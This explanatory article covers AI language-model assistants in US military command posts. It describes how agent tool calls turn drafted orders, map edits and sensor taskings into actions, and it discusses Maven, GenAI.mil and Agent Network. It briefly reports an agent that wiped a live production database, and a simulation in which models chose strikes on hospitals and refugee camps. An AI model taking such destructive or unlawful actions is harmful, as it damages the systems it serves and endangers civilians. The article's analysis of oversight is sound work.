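# Drafted Orders, Sensor Tasking and Messages as Actions by AI Command Assistants

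## Command posts and the AI assistants working in them

An AI command assistant is a language-model system that a military staff uses to plan and run operations. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in response to requests. Headquarters staff use the assistants for ordinary work such as summarizing reports, drafting orders and listing units that are short of fuel. The United States opened such models to its defense workforce in December 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was connecting them to the systems it uses to fight. Officials call the assistants decision support, meaning software that gathers information, analyses it or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Whether that description still fits is disputed, because some of their output (an order, a change to a shared map, a message to another unit)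 changes what forces do.

### Commanders, staffs and orders

A command post is the headquarters from which a unit's commander and staff run its operations. According to the Army's draft text *Command Post Operations* (2000), most of the work there is controlling the current operation, preparing for the ways it may branch, and planning later ones.

The commander holds authority over the force, and staff officers have only the authority the commander delegates to them. They collect information, work out plans, write orders and send them in the commander's name, but the officer who writes a message often lacks the authority to release it. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, subordinates answer to the commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains solely accountable for what they do with it. According to the manual, commanders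 delegate because no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them. Armies therefore rely on rules about who may decide what.

Command and control are different jobs. Command means setting the intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, such as "Hold the crossing until the division is over the river." Commanders write it personally, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Control means making adjustments as reports come in and the plan stops fitting the situation, for example by moving a company because a road has flooded. An AI assistant could stay out of command and still have a large part in control, because control depends on the reports, displays and short orders that a staff produces.

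An order, in the Army's definition, is any spoken, written or signaled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. The standard format has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), and text this regular is easy for a language model to imitate. Three kinds of order matter here, and the Army described each briefly in *FM 3-7*, an old field manual:

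- A warning order gives units advance notice of an order or action to follow, so that they can prepare.
- An operation order sets out the situation, the mission, the commander's decision and plan, and the details that units need in order to act together.
- A fragmentary order changes an operation order already issued, and normally contains only the parts that change.

The Army teaches in *Classes Of Orders*, a training text, that a warning order authorizes only planning unless it states otherwise.

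Before the staff produces the full order, the commander chooses a course of action, which is one possible plan for accomplishing the mission. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual since superseded, divides the process into seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action, analysing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing the orders. Commanders give guidance before the approval step, and a good commander will have shaped the options. But the staff has still done most of the sorting by then, as it did long before command posts used language models.

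### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only returns text. An agent is software that performs tasks on a user's behalf. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives the examples of running a scheduled search or an email campaign. Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software.

That software has a memory, a set of tools and a loop. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a program stores the instructions, documents and results so far, and includes the relevant ones in each request. The tools are functions in other systems, such as searching the message archive or sending an email, that the program describes to the model in words. In the loop, the program sends the model a request and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the program runs the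 tool, adds the result to the memory and sends the model an updated request. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit the developers set.

An assistant's text can become an action through a single tool call. Suppose engineers report that a bridge is too damaged for armored vehicles, and a staff officer asks an assistant to update the common operating picture, the shared display of where forces are and what is happening.

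1. The program sends the model the officer's request, the engineers' report and a list of tools, one of which edits objects on the map.
2. The model returns a short structured block in place of a sentence. It contains the name of the tool and the values to fill in: bridge 14, closed to heavy vehicles. Nothing outside the program has changed yet.
3. The program recognizes the block as a tool call, checks that it has the right form, and checks whether the assistant has permission to edit the map. Some programs pause at this point and ask a person to approve.
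4. The program passes the request to the map server, which rewrites the entry for bridge 14. Every screen that draws on the server now shows a closed bridge.
5. The server confirms the change, the program adds the confirmation to the memory, and the model produces its next output. That may be a note to the officer. It may also be another tool call, for instance a message to the people planning convoys.

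A convoy may now take a different road, though nobody has written an order. Without the map tool, the same model given the same report would have written a sentence suggesting that the officer update the map. The difference comes from the software around the model, above all the check in the third step, and people configure that software. Errors reach the map the same way. If the model enters 41 where the report had 14, the map shows the wrong bridge as closed, and the entry looks like any other. Illia Pashkov, founder of the AI company SINT Labs, gave Defense One a civilian example of a tool call gone wrong, in which a company's agent wiped a live production database.

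### What the American military has in service

The term "AI" is too broad to identify what a particular headquarters is using. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that military AI covers so many kinds of system that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. They note that militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees. Object recognition in video came later, and language models that draft briefings and reports came later still. Three American systems come up constantly in the current debate, and they differ considerably.

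GenAI.mil is a portal through which service members, defense civilians and contractors use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025, for back-office work among other tasks. It offers Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, the latter after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee on May 14, 2026, that the portal had over 1.2 million users (*Written Statement for the Record*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On September 22 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper,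 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. Mazol's total conflicts with that figure and was probably out of date, since it matches the July count.

Users also build agents on the portal. Stanley said in a statement that over 60,000 had been deployed, while Harper cites an official who said earlier in the year that 100,000 had been created. The numbers may differ only because not every agent that is built is put to use. Neither number measures how many agents can change anything in another system, and many are probably little more than a saved set of instructions. Still, the portal is moving closer to operations. Stanley listed real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict among the uses, and Mazol said in September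 that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to have software watch drone video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. Palantir builds the current platform, which combines drone and satellite imagery with intelligence reports, troop records and supply data, and shows commanders the result on a digital map. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command was using it by March 2026. In a memo that month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make it a program of record, which brings stable funding. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten"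 older systems for analysing data.

Maven's largest test so far is the war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September Stanley said US forces had struck that many targets in 38 days of fighting. That is about 340 targets a day, or one about every four minutes. This average gives an idea of how much material people had to review, but it doesn't show how long an officer looked at each target, because many staffs worked in parallel and some of the planning must have come earlier.

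These claims need some care, partly because the witness runs the program and was asking Congress to help expand it. The count of targets struck measures output, not whether the targets were the right ones. The 13,000 figure is also weak evidence about language-model assistants in particular, because Stanley credited computer vision, new data feeds and shared workflows without separating out anything a language model did. The user numbers are hard to reconcile too. Stanley reported over 50,000 Maven users in May, after what the statement called a four-fold increase. Mazol gave about 50,000 for January, before the war, and over 100,000 for September.

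Use of Maven is spreading. Since October 1, 2026, the Marine Corps has allowed authorized personnel at every echelon of its listed commands to have accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard also wants the system, Harper (2026) reported in late November in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. European Command has gone further. It has been working with Stanley's office to turn Maven into a command-and-control platform that replaces its older common operating picture, and the two are now developing agents for the headquarters. An agent with permission to edit that platform would be in the same position as the assistant with the bridge.

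Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in late June 2026, openly brings AI agents into targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an announcement by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. The announcement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", an assurance central to much of the later argument.

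The first half of that assurance is fairly precise. It rules out selecting or striking a target without a person. It does not cover earlier steps, such as deciding which of the day's findings become options, and the Army's planning process assigns developing options to the staff. Taken literally, the second half promises more than the Army considers possible, since the Army holds that no one person can make every important decision. It may mean only that a person with proper authority approves each strike. That may well be true, but it would leave open who or what decided the rest. The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but gives no results. A defense intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

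Other commands are trying agents with less publicity. Transportation Command had technical experts build dozens of apps, including AI bots, alongside its operators during the Iran war, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). A program called Thunderforge has brought planning agents to the Pacific and European Commands, and planning teams in one test reportedly finished mission analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality. That figure deserves little weight for now because it was reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article about an eBook from the contractor Scale AI, and the digest does not name the organization that ran the test.

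Allies share some of these systems. The United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine in a digital environment that Stanley's office developed with European Command. Private firms have also made offers to Ukraine, including the face recognition company Clearview AI. Wood and colleagues point out that the reliability of Clearview's product is uncertain.

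Large user numbers can overstate how much staff work has changed. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that staff officers at the Pentagon would hardly know that a revolution in office automation was under way. The user numbers and Canter's description may both be accurate, since having an account doesn't mean using it regularly, and the Pentagon differs from a wartime field headquarters. It has also become harder to learn who is in charge. The office that runs Maven and GenAI.mil took the name Super Intelligence Office this autumn, following a presidential order on terminology, and its website now lists only two officials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined in late November to confirm who directs the Maven program.

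Officials maintain that none of these systems takes decisions away from commanders, who still make every one. Critics, many of whom Wood and colleagues cite, reply that software can weaken human control well before a commander decides, because it frames the situation and people tend to accept what it offers.

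## How a drafted order becomes an operation

Written orders are a good test of the critics' claim that software can weaken a commander's control before the commander decides anything. Staff officers draft nearly all of an order, the commander usually reads it near the end, and every subordinate unit acts on its wording. The U.S. Army's manual for this work is FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022, revised November 2024), which replaced the planning chapters of an older staff manual.

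### From intent to the first vehicle

A brigade that receives a mission from its division goes through roughly these stages:

1. The commander gives planning guidance and later approves a course of action. In between, the staff reduces the mission to a sentence or two on who does what, when, where and why, and the commander adds the intent.
2. Operations officers write the main body of the order. Specialists in intelligence, artillery, engineering and supply write the annexes.
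3. The staff checks the parts against each other and against the division's order, looking for conflicts such as two battalions on one road at the same hour.
4. The commander signs the original. An authorized representative may sign instead, under the words "For the Commander", and a staff officer then authenticates the order.
5. The headquarters sends the order out and the units acknowledge it. Their commanders explain back how they mean to carry it out, and write orders of their own.

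An assistant can supply text at every stage, including the summary that the commander reads before signing. The checks in the later stages catch some problems but miss others, even when people write every word. According to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable planning problems, commanders sometimes don't ask hard questions about a plan until the rehearsal. A fragmentary order can still fix the plan then, but some staffs learn of a gap in the plan only in the review after the exercise.

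Units also start work long before an order is signed. Under the U.S. Army's superseded staff manual, the staff sends three warning orders, two of them before the commander approves a course of action. By default, a warning order authorizes only planning, but warning orders often authorize more. In *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual, they give the earliest time of movement and instruct units to carry out reconnaissance and other preliminary steps. The U.S. Marine Corps likewise trains officers to issue warning orders so that subordinate units can begin reconnaissance and other preparations while the headquarters is still planning.

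Suppose a drafted warning order contains the line "earliest move 0200, northern route". The battalion fuels its trucks, sends scouts north and moves its bridging equipment up behind them. At 2300 the commander finds the southern plan slightly better. Switching now would mean a three-hour delay, so the commander may reasonably stay with the north. An officer approved the warning order and nobody exceeded their authority, but the wording of the draft still influenced the choice of plan.

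### What the drafter settles

Much of an order's meaning depends on verbs that look interchangeable to an outsider. In Army usage, a unit that seizes a hill takes it by force, while a unit that secures a hill protects it from enemy action. Destroying an enemy force means leaving it unable to fight until it is rebuilt. Defeating it only requires stopping it from achieving its aim, which may take far less ammunition and result in fewer deaths. If a commander tells the staff to "deal with" the enemy at a crossroads, the drafter chooses between "destroy" and "defeat."

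Drafters also set boundaries, which determine who may fire and maneuver where. A U.S. Army lessons-learned article found that division boundaries were missing in a large 2023 exercise, and says that units without forward boundaries duplicate fires and intelligence collection while leaving gaps elsewhere. Timings and priorities of support also constrain what units can do. If the order gives one battalion priority for artillery, the other waits when both request it at once. Omissions are the hardest choices to review because there is no text for the reader to question.

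A rare side-by-side comparison shows how much these choices can vary. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts operation orders for staff training. A central agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o works step by step, querying helper agents that each hold one part of the scenario, such as each unit's purpose or the events that trigger a change of plan. One helper draws simplified maps, because the models got directions and terrain wrong in earlier text-only attempts. The paper prints a passage from the system next to an Army expert's version. Both use phase lines, named lines on the map that help a headquarters coordinate an advance.

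| | Expert's text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 25th Infantry Division | Becomes the main effort, attacks from line Apple, makes a water crossing and seizes two objectives | Advances to positions west of Apple, "facilitating" the seizure of the two objectives; no water crossing |
| Enemy group in its path | Destroy | Defeat |
| 3rd Division | Attacks to line Date and seizes a third objective | Moves to attack positions along line Fig; third objective missing |
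| 1st Armored Division | Starts moving around day 16 | Starts moving, no date |
| Boundary with the Marines | Shifts to Apple once the 25th has crossed that line | Missing |

These passages would have divisions do different things. The generated text mentions "the main effort" without naming the unit, so a supporting headquarters would have to guess whom to support first. In the expert's version, line Fig lies beyond line Date, so the generated version has the 3rd Division taking up attack positions on the far side of the ground it should be attacking. The generated version also gives the 1st Armored Division a fight that the expert gave to the 3rd Division.

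Hans and colleagues present the example as evidence of feasibility and accuracy, which seems generous. They had classed this passage as one that software could write without a human check if its inputs were right, but recommended that people verify the predicted unit positions. The comparison is a single example without scores, GPT-4o is now an old model, and an instructor can easily fix a training order. But the generated passage reads well, and a busy reviewer without the expert's version might miss the differences.

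### One phrase in a fragmentary order

A short order leaves less text to check, but it can also hide a change. Suppose a battalion is to attack at 0500. Its operation order reads in part: "A Company attacks over bridge 14 to seize Hill 210. C Company follows and assumes." A unit told to follow and assume stays close behind the lead unit, ready to take over the attack if it stalls.

At 0100 engineers close the bridge. An operations officer asks an assistant for a fragmentary order that moves the attack to a ford and delays it by half an hour. The draft comes back:

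> Change to paragraph 3. A Company attacks at 0530 across the ford to seize Hill 210. C Company follows and supports. No other changes.

The officer checks the ford and the time, finds both correct, and the order goes out. But "follow and support" is a different task, in which the second unit deals with whatever the lead unit leaves behind, such as bypassed enemy troops, prisoners and the road. C Company's commander leaves one platoon at the ford, spreads another along the road and plans for prisoners. At 0615 A Company stalls below the hill. The battalion commander calls for C Company and learns that it needs 40 minutes to assemble.

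Nobody decided to give up the second wave. Because the order was made up of changes, C Company had good reason to read the new phrase as deliberate, and the operations officer could have caught the error only by comparing the draft with the original order. Subordinate units also have little time to query an odd instruction. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, contrasts the four to eight hours students get for short planning exercises with the one or two hours that follow a real fragmentary order. A tired captain could make the same slip without AI, and software could help prevent it by displaying each new line next to the one it replaces.

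### Assistants in planning exercises

The Army's staff college has tried using AI assistants for the planning that comes before an order. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform to produce the same briefing. One agent worked through the whole scenario and the relevant doctrine, and another handled intelligence. A third combined their results into a timeline and a mission statement, and a fourth made the slides. The 14 students took about five hours, while the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents.

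The experimenters, an instructor and a student at the college, rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. They found the AI's mission statement clearer and more concise. The ratings come from a single trial without outside graders, and they measure resemblance to the students' briefing, which may itself have had faults.

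The AI briefing lacked risk assessments, which the experimenters traced to gaps in their instructions to the agents. The slide-making agent had access only to the other agents' output, not to the original scenario, so it could not restore anything they had left out. A staff that chains agents together this way needs a person to check the output against the source documents. The mission statement needs the same check, because staffs normally send it to subordinate units in the second warning order, before the commander has approved a plan.

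Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame at the college in which wording also affected the results. A model judged how two courses of action would play out against an enemy. When officers listed every friendly action in detail, the results kept favoring their own side. A shorter request, giving only the main effort and key tasks, produced results they found more realistic. The officers had used the detailed style for the first course of action and tried both styles on the second. A commander who compared the plans on such results could mistake a difference in prompt style for a difference between the plans.

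The wargame also favored the assistants in one respect. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies fought more than five enemy companies and kept 75% of its strength, which the staff thought implausibly high. The model's explanation cited full air and artillery support, which the staff had assumed would have little effect. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the battalion's strength fell, to 55% in the worst case. The officers concluded that the model's logic was sound. The reruns support only the narrower conclusion that the model applied the tables in its reference documents consistently, but they also revealed an assumption the staff had not stated.

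### Palantir's demonstrations

Palantir's public demonstrations show how the company expects drafting to fit into an operation. In March 2026 Wired magazine described several of them, drawing on software demos and Pentagon records. NDTV summarized one in which the software uses a language model such as Anthropic's Claude:

1. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery.
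2. The analyst questions the chatbot about it in ordinary language.
3. The chatbot generates possible plans in response to the analyst's requests.
4. The options go to a commander for approval.

An earlier video, which Palantir released in April 2023, shows the middle steps of the sequence. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes an operator who is monitoring Eastern Europe, finds enemy forces gathering near a border and asks the assistant for help with reconnaissance drones and a tactical response. A surveillance drone streams video that confirms an enemy tank is there. The operator then asks for three courses of action, and the suggestions include sending a fighter jet.

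In both versions a commander approves the attack. By then, an analyst and a program have identified the enemy activity, set the number of options and selected which ones the commander sees. Waiting another day to watch the tank might be the best choice, but the commander will consider it only if it is among the three options presented. A human staff usually does this sorting over hours, with several specialists, while in the demonstrations one person does it in a chat session. The demonstrations are sales material and don't show how a real headquarters uses the product.

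### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains the most detailed proposal for giving most of an orders process to software. It examines the cycle that produces the air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period, with its aircraft, call signs, targets, times and refueling. Planning begins 72 hours before the flying day.

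| Stage | Hours before flying | Main product | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air operations directive | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60–36 | Prioritized target list | Keep one current set of target data for everyone |
| Weapons and aircraft | 48–18 | Master air attack plan | Gather data for weapon choices, which planners still make; schedule the aircraft |
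| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Air tasking order, special instructions, airspace control order | Generate the documents for review |

Scheduling the aircraft now takes roughly 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a schedule in minutes, so the stage might take a few hours with review, and they call the final writing stage "a push-button operation". The proposed system does not exist, and the time savings are estimates. It is appealing because the target list now closes 36 hours before flying, and swapping in dozens of targets after that disrupts aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. One of the two saw these disruptions repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under the present method, planners working from an old spreadsheet may also strike a target that has since moved to the no-strike list.

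The study compares the scheduling problem to parcel delivery, which companies such as FedEx already solve with algorithms. The comparison is fair for the arithmetic, but when tankers run short, an air schedule also determines which target waits and which crew flies with less support. A reviewer who sees only the finished timetable may check that it works without asking whether a different target should have waited.

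On land, the Maven Smart System already sends target information and fire orders directly to artillery units once a person approves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest extending it to keep a draft ammunition order constantly up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. They warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may leave fewer people and less time for judgment, and that staff may stop cross-checking because they believe the system has done it.

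### Legal risk in the targets that models select

An order that names targets must also comply with the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often language models break that rule in a simulated air conflict. Six fictional nations, all run by the same model, played 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power plants. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models.

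| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six nations each choosing three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 selections per run. Even LLaMA's civilian strikes are about 1.4% of that total, though a single strike on a hospital is still grave. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, which may be lawful but require someone to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the casualties from each civilian or dual-use strike. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

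Half of the menu consisted of strikes, which probably pushed these numbers up, and there was no human group for comparison. The models also played governments choosing actions, which is different from drafting an order under a commander's guidance. All three models are well behind those now in use, so the rates are a poor guide to what a staff would get today. Two findings seem more likely to carry over. Under identical conditions, one model was riskier than another, so the choice of supplier is partly a choice about legal risk. Harm also grew as the simulation went on, so a staff that reviews only an assistant's first few drafts could miss the worst ones. Drinkall adds that testing whether a model refuses plainly unlawful orders isn't enough, because many hard cases, including dual-use sites, are not plainly unlawful.

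### Does an unsigned draft commit anybody?

Defenders of the decision-support label can accept all of this and still object that a draft is not an order. A company commander who found an unsigned order on the printer would have no duty to follow it. A Georgia Tech article (2026) takes this general view even of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, on the ground that they supply analysis and planning support while people make the decisions. In training material from the Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, a plan likewise becomes an order when the commander sets a time and authorizes it. Staff officers have also long drafted orders, and a colonel who signs a captain's draft still commands the brigade.

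This is correct as a claim about authority, and in some settings it also accurately describes who is in control. It fits a full operation order best, where the commander has already chosen the course of action, has time to read the text and can still correct it at a rehearsal. It also fits much of the Pentagon paperwork that Canter describes, which passes through several offices before anyone acts on it. However, Canter warns that even there, too much automation would break the chain of human accountability.

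The objection is weaker where approval comes early or covers text that can still change. An officer releases a warning order before the commander has a plan to compare it with. According to *Combat Orders*, a headquarters may issue a plan that becomes an order at a set time or when a stated event occurs, and by then the commander's approval may be many hours old. If an ammunition order is constantly updated, the version that goes out could differ from the one the commander read unless the software freezes the text for review.

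A signature also doesn't show who chose the words. That can matter legally as well as practically, because a Nuremberg tribunal held that staff officers can be guilty for drafting a criminal order. The objection is weakest for fragmentary orders in a fast fight, when an officer may spend a minute on the text and the company is on the road within the hour.

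## What happens when an assistant tasks a sensor

A headquarters directs drones, radars and scouts as well as companies and battalions. Collection tasking is the military term for directing a sensor, or the unit that operates it, to gather particular information. An assistant with the right tool could do this in a message as short as the one that closed bridge 14. Tasking a sensor has consequences even though, unlike an attack order, it only directs the sensor to look. Somebody has to fly the drone, something else goes unwatched in the meantime, and the other side may notice.

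### From a question to a report

Suppose a brigade is defending a river with two crossings and has one antitank company to spare. The commander wants to know which crossing the enemy's reserve will use. The staff gets from that question to a report in six steps.

| Step | In the example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Information need | Which crossing will the enemy reserve use? | Commander |
| Requirement | Look for tracked vehicles on the north and south roads; report by 0200 | Intelligence officer |
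| Choice of sensor | The brigade's drone, which is now watching the supply road | Intelligence officer recommends |
| Tasking | "Leave the supply road. Watch both crossing roads from 2200." | Operations officer |
| Collection | The drone platoon flies the mission | Drone platoon |
| Report | "Fourteen tanks on the north road at 0035" | Drone platoon; the intelligence officer judges whether it answers the question |

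US Army doctrine separates recommending a sensor from tasking it. Under *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (ATP 2-01, 2014), the intelligence officer leads the work of analysing requirements, recommending sensors and later assessing the results. The operations officer tasks the units and retasks them when necessary. The staff does this through warning orders, fragmentary orders and operation orders, which it also uses to send companies into an attack.

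Tasking a unit's sensor is an order to that unit, because its soldiers must do the work. A drone platoon has to launch, fly and recover the aircraft, and scouts have to drive to a place from which they can see. An older US Army manual, *TTPs For Reconnaissance And Surveillance And Intelligence Support To Counterreconnaissance*, states that once the commander signs the order, the taskings in it are the commander's missions "regardless of who actually wrote it". Under that rule, a signed tasking binds the platoon equally whether an assistant or a captain drafted it.

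Practice is less strict than the table. According to the older manual, the operations officer often has no time to write separate reconnaissance missions, so the intelligence officer writes them. In some units, the intelligence officer may also task sensors directly once the commander and the operations officer have approved the collection plan. Scouts may leave while the plan is still a rough draft and receive changes later. An assistant that both recommends and issues sensor tasks would therefore be taking a shortcut that staffs already take.

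A headquarters can task only what it controls. If the best drone belongs to the division, the brigade sends a request, and the division decides whether to move it. In JP 2-01, the US Department of Defense's manual on joint and national intelligence, tasking includes identifying, coordinating and positioning sensors as well as assigning them work. Under the same manual, the intelligence annex to an operation order assigns intelligence tasks. An assistant that sends the division a request hasn't given an order, provided that someone there weighs the request. If software at the division accepts requests automatically, the request has the same effect as an order.

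### What changes when a sensor moves

When the drone leaves for the crossings, nobody is watching the supply road. A raiding party could mine it during those four hours, and the tasking would not show this risk because it includes only the new target. A human operations officer may remember why the drone was over the road. An assistant will have that information only if it appears in its instructions or in a document it has retrieved.

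Tasking a sensor can also expose it. A radar sends out energy that an enemy can detect and trace to its source, and scouts are easier to see when they move. Even a drone that transmits very little may show the enemy which crossing the brigade is worried about.

The report then changes the picture people use for later decisions. If the drone finds tanks in the north, the antitank company goes north, the artillery plans its fires there, and the next collection plan is based on the tanks being there. A blank result needs more care, because once it is a symbol on a map, people can easily read "the drone saw nothing on the south road" as "the south road is clear".

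The other side may mistake the observation for the start of an attack, which is the effect with the largest potential consequences. Such mistakes have caused two recent disputes between governments.

### Radar lock-on in 2018 and 2025

A search radar sweeps an area to find what is there. A fire-control radar stays on one target to measure its position and speed precisely enough to aim a missile or gun. Aircraft and ships carry receivers that detect both. A crew that sees a radar switch from sweeping to tracking a single target may expect a missile, and the crew's rules of engagement may let it fire first.

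On December 20, 2018, a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft was photographing a South Korean destroyer in the Sea of Japan. In *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel*, Japan's Ministry of Defense accused the destroyer of directing its fire-control radar at the aircraft several times, based on the frequency, strength and waveform of the signals. The aircraft's crew took safety measures and called the ship on three radio frequencies but got no answer. The ministry also cited a 2014 code for encounters at sea, which treats aiming such a radar as a simulated attack that a commander might avoid.

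South Korea denied it. An official told The Independent that the destroyer was rescuing a North Korean fishing boat and had picked up the low-flying aircraft with an optical camera, without emitting radio waves. South Korea also complained that the aircraft had flown threateningly low. Japan put the closest approach at about 500 metres, at an altitude of about 150 metres. South Korea rejected a proposal to compare Japan's recordings with the ship's radar data, so the central fact remains in dispute.

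A camera and a fire-control radar can both help show what an aircraft is doing. The radar gives the more precise track, so a program that ranks sensors by precision would have a reason to pick it. But the aircraft's pilot would see the radar's use as a possible attack, whatever the program was trying to find out.

The 2025 case is harder because the search radar and the fire-control radar were the same piece of equipment. On December 6, J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* illuminated Japanese F-15s with radar southeast of Okinawa, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025). They did so from 16:32 to 16:35 and intermittently from 18:37 to 19:08. China argued that switching on a search radar is a normal flight-safety procedure. Japan's defense minister replied in *Remarks by Defense Minister against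 China’s Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025) that a fighter's radar both searches and controls fire, and that the pilot being illuminated cannot clearly tell which it is doing.

If the minister was right about that, the pilots couldn't have known the radar's purpose, even if the Chinese crews were only looking around. Japan also argued that a crew using radar for safety would not use it intermittently. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Japan’s Accusation of Chinese Naval Carrier-Based Aircraft* (2025), China's foreign ministry rejected the whole complaint as a false accusation and blamed close-in reconnaissance by Japanese fighters.

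Advance notice might have helped. Japan acknowledged in *Japan Ministry of Defense Statement on the Radar Incident* (2025) that a Chinese warship did radio a Japanese vessel that flight training was about to start. But the message did not give the scale or airspace of the training, and Japan found no formal notice to pilots. Japan also claimed in the statement that the F-15s never used their own radar against the carrier's aircraft.

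Most of the detail comes from Japan, which was a party to both disputes, and neither government's account mentions AI. The incidents still show that a tasking can matter to another country before anyone fires. An officer may need to consider the choice between a camera and a radar, even if the choice between two cameras can be left to the assistant. An assistant that can task radars therefore needs to know which of them emit, who is nearby and how they are likely to interpret the radar's use.

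### How software chooses where to look

Officers usually weigh these effects by judgment, while a program that schedules sensors needs numbers. Decision theory provides a standard measure, the expected value of information. It is the improvement a commander can expect from deciding after a report instead of deciding now:

> EVI = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *r* is a possible report, *a* is an action open to the commander, *U(a)* is the payoff from that action and *E* is the expected value. The sum adds up the expected payoff of the best action after each possible report, weighted by the probability of that report. The formula then subtracts the expected payoff of the best action without a report.

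In the river example, the staff thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy reserve will use the north crossing and a 40% chance that it will use the south one. The commander gets 10 points for putting the antitank company at the crossing the reserve uses and 0 otherwise. Without more information, the commander should choose north, for an expected 6 points.

Now suppose the drone's report would be right 90% of the time, whichever crossing the enemy uses. It would report "north" with probability 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and a commander who then chose north would be right 93% of the time. It would report "south" with probability 0.42, and a commander who then chose south would be right 86% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.58 × 9.3 + 0.42 × 8.6, or about 9 points, so the drone's information is worth 3 points. By the same method, a ground radar that is right 70% of the time gives an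 expected 7 points, so its information is worth 1.

These values don't include the effects of moving the sensor. Suppose the staff assigns a penalty of 2.5 points for no longer watching the supply road and 1.2 points for the risk of exposing the radar.

| Costs the program counts | Net value of drone | Net value of radar | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | Drone |
| Lost watch on the supply road | 0.5 | 1.0 | Radar |
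| Lost watch and radar exposure | 0.5 | −0.2 | Drone |

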